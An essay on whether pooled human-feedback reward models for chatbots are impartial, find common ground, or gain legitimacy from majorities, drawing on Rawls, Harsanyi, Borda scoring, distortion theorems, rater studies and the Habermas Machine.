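In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls rejected adding up gains and losses across people. A person can sensibly accept an hour in the dentist's chair to avoid a month of toothache, because the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. Utilitarians apply this reasoning across people, so that one person's relief can outweigh another's pain. Rawls objected that this ignores the separateness of persons, since the one who suffers gets nothing in return. His particular target was the sympathetic spectator, who feels everybody's desires as their own and so in effect merges them into the desires of one person. Rawls thought that this confused impersonality with impartiality. A defender who infers that a reward is impartial because it belongs to nobody may be making the same mistake.

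Rawls also had people choose without knowing who they were, but he gave them no probabilities. Behind this "veil of ignorance", he argued, they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities for everyone. They would then accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst off.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that choosing only by the worst possible outcome leads to absurd decisions. In his example, someone with a dull, badly paid job in New York is offered a much better one in Chicago, but would have to fly there and might die in a crash. Under the rule, they should stay in New York. Rawls had a partial answer, because he meant his reasoning to apply to the basic institutions of a society, not to everyday choices.

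Part of the utilitarian reply to the objection about the separateness of persons seems right. Adding up people's good doesn't merge the people, since each term in the sum is one person's good and counts because it is good for that person. The aggregation theorem supports this reply because it doesn't require anyone to imagine living every life. A dentist with time for only one of two patients also has to compare their pain somehow, and refusing to compare won't help either of them.

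But this reply establishes only that one person's loss can be justified, not that the person has received anything in return for it.

The remaining disagreement is clearer in an example like the one the economist Peter Diamond used against Harsanyi in 1967. A doctor has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. Giving it to the first patient produces the same sum of expected welfare as tossing a coin, yet most people think the coin is fairer. If they are right, an impartial decision-maker may violate expected utility theory, so one condition of the aggregation theorem need not hold. A utilitarian can answer that being denied a chance is itself a harm and should be counted in the sum.

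### What comparisons leave out

Even if Harsanyi was right, a pooled reward would be impartial only if it matched his sum of utilities, or came close. Under idealized conditions the reward ranks responses by Borda score, which counts every rater equally but adds up positions in rankings instead of utilities. With three responses, each rater in effect gives 1 to their favourite, ½ to the next and 0 to the last. The Borda score equals average utility if everyone's utilities really are evenly spaced like this, but we can't tell from comparisons whether they are.

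In the A, B and C example, 55 percent of raters rank A over B over C, and 45 percent rank B over C over A. Many utilities fit these rankings.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** the 55 percent | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| the 45 percent | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.55 | **0.945** | 0.225 |
| **Case 2:** the 55 percent | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| the 45 percent | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Average | **0.955** | 0.505 | 0.4275 |

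In the first case, the larger group hardly minds getting B, while the smaller group gets nothing from A. In the second, the smaller group is happy with anything, while the larger group badly wants A. Raters who always choose what they prefer would make the same comparisons in both cases, so the reward model would rank B first in both. In the second case, users would lose almost half of what they could have had. A more sophisticated voting rule wouldn't help, because identical comparisons can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

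Real people are less consistent, which helps a little. Someone with a slight preference will sometimes pick the other response, so a large dataset contains a little information about how much people care. Halpern and colleagues explain why this isn't enough. The average utility could be recovered if the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with the difference in utility. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, the probability levels off as it approaches 100 percent, so the choices of a rater who desperately needs a response can't fully reflect how strong that need is.

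The college chatbot example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a fifth of the students value information about the Pell Grant at 1 and other information at 0, while the rest value the other information at 0.1 and the grant information at 0. Each student chooses the grant information with probability σ(η × the difference in utility), where η measures how reliably people choose what they prefer and is set at 5. The students who need the grant choose its information 99 percent of the time and the others choose it 38 percent of the time, which makes an even split overall. The split would also be even if no student cared either way, yet here the grant information has an average utility of 0.2 and the alternative only 0.08.

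Developers could collect more information from each rater. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons from each rater, or a choice of the best of three responses, reveal the mix of rater types if preferences have a fairly simple structure. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### How much average welfare can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible damage with a quantity from voting theory. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses between responses in the same noisy way as the students. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, while a distortion of 3 means users might get a third of the average utility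 that was possible.

Some loss is unavoidable. With one comparison per rater and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 2.5 when η is 5 and close to η/2 when η is large. The proof uses a population much like the students, in which a few people care intensely about one response, the rest care slightly about the others, and every comparison splits evenly. No method can then find the valuable response except by luck.

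Pooling can do worse. If developers impose no penalty for drifting from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of that expression, about 6.4 when η is 5, and at least about η when η is large. The expression is squared because Borda scores compare the winner and the best response with random opponents rather than with each other, so the bend in the curve can introduce error twice. Nash learning from human feedback, which compares whole language models by how often raters would prefer their responses, achieves the best possible guarantee.

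The penalty for drift makes the worst case far worse. Suppose η is 5 and 97 percent of users value response Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 3 percent value Y at 1 and the rest at 0. Z makes up 99 percent of the responses that developers draw for comparison. X and Y both lose to Z nearly every time, but Y loses slightly less often because 3 percent of users strongly prefer it, so it gets a higher reward than X. This wouldn't matter if the language model learned to give Z. But if the model starts out giving X or Y almost every time, and the penalty keeps it from reaching Z, training moves it from X to Y. Average utility then falls towards 0.03, whereas always giving X would yield about 0.19. Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this type can grow exponentially with η. They can grow without limit if the two responses in each pair aren't independent draws.

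*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its subtitle. It attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the starting model gives. When RLHF is modified to cap extreme rewards, its distortion is roughly proportional to η × B in a representative range of penalties, where B limits the mismatch on a logarithmic scale. With no mismatch, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

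The two results are compatible, and Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) had also predicted that Borda scoring would probably do better there. Developers should therefore collect comparisons of their own model's responses and be wary of reusing comparisons of another model's.

"Decent" is a modest claim, because even under the best possible guarantee, users can lose more than half of the achievable average when η is 5. The constant factor could add to the loss. But these are worst cases over every imaginable population, and a typical chatbot's users may lose much less. Under good conditions, then, a pooled reward roughly approximates Harsanyi's sum.

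### Raters are not the people affected

All these theorems assume that the raters are a random sample of the users. The roughly 40 contractors who trained InstructGPT were not. Harsanyi's observer might also be anyone a policy affects, including people who never use the chatbot. A perfect sum over raters could therefore still be partial, much like the landlords' vote.

How much the choice of raters matters is partly an empirical question. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The study used a language model without safety training so that some responses would be offensive.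 When several people rated the same response on the same scale, they disagreed 85 percent of the time.

Some of the disagreement was related to participants' gender, politics and race. After allowing for other characteristics, Ali and colleagues estimate that men rated responses 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more so than White participants did.

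Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train separate copies of seven small language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

| Training feedback | Measure | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal rather than conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White rather than Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
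| Female rather than male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences are statistically significant but fairly small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between female and male feedback. How the ratings were combined also mattered more than the raters' gender. When Ali and colleagues replaced the individual ratings with majority votes, the reduction shrank to 0.158. Having fewer training examples might explain part of that gap, but averaging the ratings for each response also leaves fewer examples, and it still lowered toxicity by 0.229.

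People within each group were far from unanimous about toxicity, scoring between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Replacing male raters with female ones thus replaces one mixture of opinions with another. The study also covers only two Western countries and has relatively few conservatives and older people, so it can't show how much would change with a globally representative set of raters.

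In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that the opinions reward models favour on controversial topics poorly matched those of several demographic groups. The models could also systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to favour a particular group's preferences wasn't enough to solve the problem.

Even a representative sample with equal weights might not maximise average welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats the training data as a mixture of sources and examines how average welfare would change if one source counted slightly more. If the weights were already the best possible, no such change would help. Ordinary anonymous training guarantees only that these effects average to zero across the sources, so giving some raters more weight might still raise average welfare.

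### The view from everywhere

A system might become impartial by absorbing so many standpoints that none dominates. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) explores this idea for language models. Rawls asked people to set aside their class, race and gender, which nobody can fully do. A language model has none of these to set aside, but it has learned from the writing of people with every sort of identity. Neuman suggests that its judgments might approximate a "view from everywhere", in contrast to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's detached "view from nowhere". A pooled reward has a similar appeal, since it combines many people's judgments and has no social position of its own.

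Neuman proposes several ways to test the idea. Researchers could ask a model to choose a policy with no assigned identity, then as a rich or poor person, and then without being told which position it would occupy. They could invent groups, such as "Orins" and "Belans", so that the model couldn't rely on familiar associations. They could also compare models before and after training on human feedback to find out where any apparent fairness comes from. Neuman promises data comparing human and model judgments in his abstract, but his draft describes the tests without reporting results, so the view from everywhere remains a hypothesis.

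Neuman himself gives reasons to doubt that such a reward is impartial. Affluent, educated and English-speaking people produce a disproportionate share of the text that models learn from. Training may also reward a calm, balanced tone that sounds impartial whether or not the content is. And one moderate answer can hide the fact that several groups of people hold incompatible values.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young made a more general objection in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). She argued that nobody can judge from outside every social position. The ideal of doing so, she argued, helps powerful groups because their standpoint passes for neutral, while everyone else seems to be arguing for their own interests.

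The question of when Malaysia became independent, discussed in *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), shows how this might happen in a reward. The usual answer is 1957, when Malaya became independent. But Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, and someone from Sabah may reasonably prefer that date. If most raters come from the peninsula, a pooled reward will probably favour 1957, and the answer will look like a plain fact instead of one region's history.

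Chua and colleagues also asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. In 79 percent of cases, a majority accepted at least two of the responses, although a single-winner rule would keep only one. This is weaker evidence of distinct standpoints than it seems. The participants accepted about 65 percent of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern in roughly 80 percent of prompts.

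Young's objection also applies to the tools researchers use to detect bias. In Ali and colleagues' study, models scored higher on emotional awareness after training on feedback from liberal or White raters, and lower on toxicity after training on feedback from female raters. Ali and colleagues describe both results as improvements, but the scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which has its own training history. If its standard of emotional awareness already resembles that of liberal and White raters, models trained on their feedback would score higher for that reason alone. Ali and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but the experts have social positions too.

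Young wanted oppressed groups to have their own representatives in public debate and a veto over policies that affect them directly, rather than leaving decisions to whoever has the power to make them. Pooling raters' choices offers neither, because raters submit them separately and the reward model keeps no record of which group made them.

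## Does pooling find common ground?

Pooling gives no group a veto, but it may still favour responses that every group can accept. In the example with responses A, B and C, the larger group liked A best and the smaller group liked it least. Pooling put B first because nobody ranked it last. A defender can say that a good mediator does the same, and that the result matches nobody's own ranking because it favours the answer that divides people least.

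### Breadth of acceptance

Some mathematics supports this defence. A response's Borda score is the average share of its rivals that raters place below it, so moving from last to second-last in one person's ranking raises the score as much as moving from second to first in another's. Suppose raters rank ten responses. A response that everyone ranks second beats eight of its nine rivals each time and scores 0.89. A response that 80 percent of raters rank first and the rest rank last scores 0.80. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support.

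This protection depends on the minority's size, however. In the A, B and C example, if a share p of raters belongs to the larger group, A scores p and B scores 1 − p/2. A therefore wins once the larger group exceeds two thirds, even though everyone else ranks A last. Borda scoring protects a minority of 45 percent from its worst option, but not a minority of 30 percent.

### The charge of blandness

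Critics have long said that Borda scoring favours bland options. Halpern and colleagues cite the voting theorists Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki for the classic version of this criticism, in which an option that many people find tolerable beats distinctive ones that some love and others hate.

Suppose a chatbot can write a funny, a sentimental or a generic wedding speech. Forty-five percent of raters like the funny speech best and the sentimental one least, and another 45 percent have the opposite ranking. The remaining 10 percent like the generic speech best and are evenly split on which of the other two is better. The generic speech has a Borda score of 0.55 and the others 0.475 each, so the generic speech comes first even though only 10 percent of raters like it best.

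Whether this is a good compromise depends on how much people like their second choice, which comparisons don't record. If most raters enjoy the generic speech nearly as much as their favourite, it is the best choice on average. If they barely tolerate it, either of the others would have been better.

It also matters whether people have to share the result. A committee that can buy only one carpet has good reason to choose one that nobody hates. Two couples planning separate weddings don't need to agree on a speech, so a chatbot could write each couple the kind they like. The complaint about blandness is therefore strongest for matters of taste. It is weaker for questions like how a public service should describe a disputed election, where there is some value in everyone getting the same answer.

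Someone deliberately looking for common ground would also want to know whether everyone finds a response acceptable or half love it and half hate it. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to every rater with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that favors equality would choose the first. One comparison from each rater can't reveal which response is which, so a pooled reward may happen to favor a compromise but can't systematically select for one.

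### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

A response that every rater prefers to the alternative is the clearest candidate for common ground. Borda scoring always ranks such a response above the alternative, but a reward model that computes every score from the same parameters may not.

Suppose a reward model scores a response as a weighted sum of only two features, its detail and its accuracy. Sixty percent of raters value a response at its detail plus its accuracy. The other 40 percent value it at half its accuracy minus its detail. Both groups like accuracy, but the second dislikes detail. The raters compare responses P, Q and R, and the developer fits the Bradley-Terry model to the results. The reward model later scores a new response, S.

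| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the 60 percent | Value to the 40 percent | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 5 | −2 | 0.54 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 0.27 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S (new) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.14 |

Everyone prefers S to R because S is more accurate and isn't longer. Yet S gets a lower reward because the fitted weight on accuracy is negative.

The mistake comes from treating a 60-to-40 split as a small difference in quality. Sixty percent of raters prefer P to Q, so the fitted reward for P is slightly higher, by 0.27. P and Q differ only by one unit of detail, so that unit must be worth 0.27. Sixty percent also prefer Q to R, so that gap is 0.27 as well. But Q has two more units of detail than R, which should be worth 0.54. The gap can be 0.27 only if accuracy has a weight of about −0.14 per unit.

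In this example nobody had compared S with R before training. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference even when the developer has every rater's complete ranking, including the pair they all agree on. The proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. Two groups of raters disagree about every pair except one, a response and its copy. Because those two have almost the same features, ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. The disputed pairs differ much more in their features, so they largely determine the fit. The result holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of others.

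Making the reward model more flexible doesn't guarantee a solution. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, allow the reward to be a polynomial, in which features can be squared or multiplied together, and prove that the reversal can still happen for any fixed degree. Their example for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer and suitable limits on the size of the parameters. They conjecture, but don't prove, that it also holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the kind of network used in actual language models.

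These are existence proofs, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Micha, one of the paper's co-authors, concludes in a short summary also titled *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2025) that it may be time to reconsider which algorithms developers use when preferences are diverse. This is a reasonable call for research, but exact unanimity is rare among many raters.

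Unanimity is less rare among a few written principles, which is why Hollender and Kraiczy apply the theorem to methods like Constitutional AI, treating each principle as a voter. If the principles are helpfulness and harmlessness, a response could get a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less toxic. Neither principle would support that ranking, and nor would anyone who accepted the list.

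One repair, from Ge and colleagues, keeps the linear reward but changes the voting rule. Their method considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It fills the ranking from the top, and of the responses that could still take each place, it picks the one that beats the most others in pairwise majority votes. Many developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, but Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule based on those choices alone also violates unanimous preferences in some cases.

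Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead. They prove that a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between responses equally, every difference has the same size, and at least two voters differ. Developers can rescale the differences to the same size, but covering all directions equally is harder and may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

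### Nine ways of saying the same thing

In the A, B and C example, A overtakes B when C becomes rare in the comparisons. Duplicates of A can have the same effect, and language models often produce the same answer in several wordings. If the software generates nine versions of A instead of one, and raters have no consistent preference among them, B is compared with a version of A in nine of its ten comparisons and wins only 45 percent of those. B's score then falls from 0.725 to 0.505, below the 0.51 that each version of A scores.

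Voting theorists call near-duplicate options clones. Halpern and colleagues describe work by Procaccia and coauthors, who set two conditions for a method when someone adds a response almost identical to an existing one. The two responses should receive almost the same reward, and the rewards of all the earlier responses should hardly change, but ordinary Bradley-Terry training fails this test.

Procaccia and coauthors fix this by weighting the comparisons. They treat every possible response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. They weight each response in the data by the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Nine paraphrases in one region share that region's weight, so together they count about as much as a single version would. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights,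 and a small penalty discourages extreme rewards.

The repair works if the share of raters preferring one response to another changes gradually as the wording changes. But a small change in wording can sometimes shift that share sharply. "You can take these two medicines together" and "You can't take these two medicines together" differ by two characters but give opposite advice. Someone has to choose a measure of similarity that treats such sentences as dissimilar, and a different measure gives different weights and perhaps a different compromise.

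### How training narrows the result

Training magnifies small gaps in reward, so a language model may end up rarely giving some acceptable responses even if the reward model scores them all almost equally. Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to give two responses, and raters prefer one of them 55 to 45. After strong training, with β at 20, it gives the preferred response 98 percent of the time.

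Researchers call this narrowing preference collapse. Halpern and colleagues explain that it can happen even when the reward supports a broader range of responses, and that it can amplify majority views. It also makes the earlier faults more serious. A few extra paraphrases might shift a score slightly. That would hardly matter in a ranking of search results, where people can look at the second entry, but in a chatbot trained hard on the reward it can decide which answer nearly everybody gets.

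Developers can limit the damage by training less aggressively. This preserves some variety, but it doesn't show whether people agree on the responses that remain.

### Can a reward model tell agreement from disagreement?

A method that finds common ground should at least behave differently when there is none. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on two datasets of responses to open-ended requests, most of which came from real users. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5.

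A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs were diverging, and in HelpSteer2, 24 percent were. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs to find out what people disagreed about. A pair could have several causes.

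| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| An ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements come from differences in what people want, although three of the paper's authors judged which ones did, and they agreed only moderately well. Even disagreements about errors can be reasonable, since one reader may miss a mistake or care about it less.

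To see how reward models handle such pairs, Zhang and colleagues trained several from the language model Llama-3-8B, using either the majority's choice on each pair or every rater's judgment separately. They tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset. A reward model that reflected disagreement would give the two responses in a diverging pair similar scores. The test therefore measures how often a diverging pair has a smaller gap between its scores than a pair on which raters agreed. Guessing would be right half the time, a score of 0.5.

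| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority choices only | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every rater's judgment | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Best distributional model | 0.615 | 0.648 |

The ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing. Two larger existing models, Skywork and Nemotron, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. So the gap between scores was, if anything, a little wider when people disagreed, perhaps because a large difference in length or format both divides raters and affects the score.

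Using every rater's judgment didn't help, which weakens the hope that pooling will find consensus if developers keep minority votes. The distributional models, which give each response a spread of scores, did better, and the one that scored highest on MultiPref also predicted which response people chose as accurately as the ordinary models did. But a score of about 0.65 still means frequent mistakes. The models are small or fairly old by current standards, so newer ones may do better.

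Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare the same responses and allowed it to declare a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8 percent of the pairs on which raters disagreed, almost exactly as often as when they agreed. When raters were divided over whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the judge favoured complying in 68 percent of cases and refusing in 18 percent, and declared the rest ties. A developer who trained on these judgments would get a consistent policy on refusals, but the consistency would come from the judge rather than from agreement among the raters.

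### When several answers are acceptable

People who prefer different responses may still find each other's choices acceptable. The usual comparison format hides this, because a rater who must pick one of two good answers appears to reject the other. In their Malaysian study, Chua and colleagues instead asked participants to judge separately whether each response was acceptable, and to explain why. Participants accepted more than one of the three responses to a prompt in 70 percent of cases.

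One prompt concerned the phrase "gaji buta", which means being paid for doing nothing. All three raters accepted a response that criticised institutional bias in how people use the phrase. Two also accepted a more practical response, and two accepted one that weighed several points of view. A rule that keeps only the most accepted response would drop both of the others, although most raters accepted each of them.

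Chua and colleagues add up what such a rule would discard across all 107 prompts. They label the three responses to each prompt A, B and C; these labels are unrelated to those in the earlier example.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where it is the single winner | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Prompts where at least two of three raters accept it | 79 | 80 | 73 |

A looks dominant and C marginal when each prompt has a single winner, but all three are close when counted by majority support. This contrast probably exaggerates the effect. In 44 prompts, responses tied for most accepted and an arbitrary rule picked the winner. That rule may account for much of A's lead over B.

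To check their result, Chua and colleagues also calculated the share of prompts where all three raters accepted two or more responses, which was 21.5 percent. This doesn't rule out indiscriminate acceptance either, since accepting responses at random at the participants' overall rate would produce about 18 percent.

Chua and colleagues show that people who prefer one answer often have no objection to another, but they didn't train a reward model. A pooled reward gives every response a score, so it need not discard the runners-up as a single-winner rule does. The runners-up disappear only if later training is strong enough to turn small gaps in score into near certainty that the model will give the top response. Developers could measure common ground more directly by asking people what they can accept as well as what they prefer.

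### Systems designed to find agreement

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built systems designed to look for agreement, which differ from pooling at the crucial step. Bakker and colleagues described the first in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model used these opinions to draft several statements that the group might endorse.

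To choose among the drafts, the system used a reward model that Bakker and colleagues had trained on people's ratings of earlier statements. Unlike a pooled reward model, this one received a particular person's written opinion along with the statement, and predicted how that person would rate it. The system made a prediction for each member of the group, combined the predictions with an explicit welfare function, and returned the statement with the highest combined score.

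Participants preferred these statements more than 70 percent of the time to ones from a language model that had only received instructions in a prompt, and more than 65 percent of the time to the best opinion written by a group member. A version without the final selection step did worse, which suggests that predicting each person's rating helped. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the statement, so the statement's content depended on whose views the system had received.

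The successor is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate decisions come from free and equal discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *Science* in 2024. It works in rounds:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion on a political or social question.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. A personalized reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
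4. A voting rule called the Schulze method, which builds a ranking from majority contests between pairs, combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement.
5. The participants write criticisms of it, and the system drafts and selects again with the criticisms as additional input.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members tended to hold more similar views after the process. The revised statements also gave weight to dissenting criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's opinion. The researchers obtained similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members they had selected to resemble the British population.

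Fifty-six percent is a modest lead, and the human mediators were participants given the role, so the comparison doesn't show that the system can replace a skilled professional. The system also doesn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. A more basic objection is that the participants never spoke to one another. Habermas thought agreement had authority because people reached it by giving each other reasons, and here a machine read the reasons and wrote the conclusion. The charge of blandness also applies, since a group may endorse a statement because it leaves the difficult part of the question open. The ratings for clarity and informativeness are some evidence against this, but people can still endorse a paragraph more easily than they can agree on a specific policy, such as a tax rate.

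Both systems train one network on many people's ratings, so they share data across individuals. But the network receives each person's opinion as an input, which gives it information about the disagreement that is hidden context for a pooled reward model. The systems predict each person's preferences separately before combining them, so they can distinguish a statement that everyone would accept from one that half the group would love and the other half reject. Their success is evidence that AI can help people find common ground, but hardly evidence for pooling, because the consensus depends on representing individuals first.

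Sometimes no single statement will satisfy a group. Generative social choice, which Halpern and colleagues mention alongside the Habermas Machine, also uses language models to write statements on a group's behalf. It aims to produce a short list of statements in which every sufficiently large group of participants finds one that represents it, so people who can't agree on one answer don't have to settle for the one they mind least.

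## Can a majority of raters give the reward authority?

When a group can't agree, it can take a vote. People on the losing side often accept the result even though they think it is mistaken, because they regard the vote as a fair way to decide. This standing is called legitimacy. A defender of pooling might say that a reward model has it too, since many people made the comparisons and every comparison counted. That is true only if majority rule creates legitimacy and the pooled reward follows the majority.

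### Why follow a majority?

The simplest argument for majority rule is that everyone should have an equal say. If two friends want pizza and a third wants noodles, choosing noodles would give one person's wish more weight than two other people's. This assumes that all three have about the same amount at stake. If the third friend can't eat wheat, a two-to-one vote is a much weaker reason to choose pizza.

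In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, which may be a tie. It must be anonymous, so that only the number of votes on each side matters. It must be neutral, meaning that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. And if an option that is tied or ahead gains a supporter, it must win.

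The proof is short. When the votes are equal, switching everyone's side leaves the totals unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. When one option has more votes, its surplus supporters could create a tie by abstaining. If they then voted one at a time, the first vote would break the tie in that option's favor, and the rest couldn't undo that.

Each condition is a moral choice. A criminal jury that must be unanimous to convict isn't neutral, because most people think punishing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. If one response gives out a stranger's home address and the other declines to, few people would want a rule that treats the two alike. The theorem also covers only two options. Raters compare two responses at a time, but the reward model has to rank all of them.

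The Marquis de Condorcet published a different argument in 1785, now called the jury theorem. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, and that voters judge independently and are each right more than half the time. A majority is then more reliable than any single voter, and it approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If 101 voters are each right 60 percent of the time, the chance of a correct majority is

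Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101,

which is about 98 percent. With 11 voters it is about 75 percent. But if each of the 101 voters is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time.

Raters' independence matters as much as their competence. Suppose that on 70 percent of questions each rater is right 75 percent of the time, but on the other 30 percent each is right only 25 percent of the time, because the wrong answer is longer and sounds more confident. Each rater is right 60 percent of the time overall, but the majority is right no more than 70 percent of the time, however many raters vote. Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan describe this sort of shared error in *Position*, a 2026 workshop paper arguing that developers should align AI with people's aspirations instead of their combined preferences. They write that raters judge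 by fluency, confidence and length when a task is beyond their expertise.

The theorem also concerns many people answering the same question, whereas InstructGPT's developers usually had one contractor judge each comparison. A reward model can still draw on many raters by learning from similar comparisons, but we can't use Condorcet's calculation to work out how reliable that makes it.

### Authority and coercion

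*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) distinguishes deciding which rules an AI system should follow from making it follow them, and places RLHF in the second category. A company could use the same method to fit a reward model to the judgments of ten moral philosophers or of the whole public. Using many raters therefore doesn't by itself make the reward democratic. That depends on whether the affected people decided whose judgments should count and what they should be used for.

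Steingrüber and Baum compare democratic approaches, in which the affected people choose the rules, with "epistocratic" ones, in which experts do. If a company could prove that its rules were correct, it wouldn't need anybody's vote. But reasonable people disagree about what is right, whether there is a single right answer, and how anyone would find it. This leaves what they call a justificatory gap, which democrats hope to fill with a fair political procedure.

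Some arguments for democracy are instrumental, meaning they appeal to better results. People may know what is good for them better than experts do, although Steingrüber and Baum point out that voters sometimes seem to choose against their own interests. The jury theorem might also show that large groups find the right answer, but the same theorem can also support a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that made democracy attractive.

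Other arguments hold that imposing rules on people is wrong whatever the results. Steingrüber and Baum consider two versions. A company might be claiming authority over users, meaning the power to give them new reasons to act, as a teacher does by setting homework. Or it might be coercing them by restricting what they can do, as a police officer can. They think that coercion is the more promising argument, because AI systems rarely issue orders but often limit people's options. A self-driving car with a built-in speed limit doesn't tell its passenger to slow down. It just drives slowly, and if anyone is coercing the passenger, it is the people who set the limit. (Coyne's model of authority concerns a different relationship, between raters and the designers who agree to accept their decisions.)

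The argument from coercion requires four claims, and Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with each.

| Claim | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| An AI system's rules can coerce its users. | An assistant that won't order meat coerces nobody who can easily use another assistant or walk to a shop. |
| The coercion would be unjustified. | Someone uncertain about morality needs a reason to be confident that coercion is wrong. Rules for acting under moral uncertainty might also justify the company's choice. |
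| A democratic procedure would justify it. | The procedure's own rules, such as equal votes, need a justification too. And everyone may agree on too little to govern the system. |
| Expert rule couldn't avoid it. | Experts could avoid it by ensuring that people can choose among systems with different rules. |

They conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone. For at least some uses, they favour combining expert judgment with public participation on selected matters, and adding safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems that all follow the same values. They leave open who should make which decisions.

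The safeguard against uniformity needs particular attention when rewards are pooled. If several companies hired similar raters and combined their comparisons in the same way, a user who disliked one chatbot's answer might get much the same answer from the others. Being able to switch companies would then do little to reduce coercion.

### Pooled rewards and majorities

A pooled reward can't get its authority from a majority of raters when it contradicts their preference. In the example with responses A, B and C, 55 percent of raters prefer A to B, but B gets the higher score. If those raters complained about getting B, the company couldn't tell them they had been outvoted.

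With only two possible responses, this wouldn't happen, because each response's Borda score would be its share of the votes.

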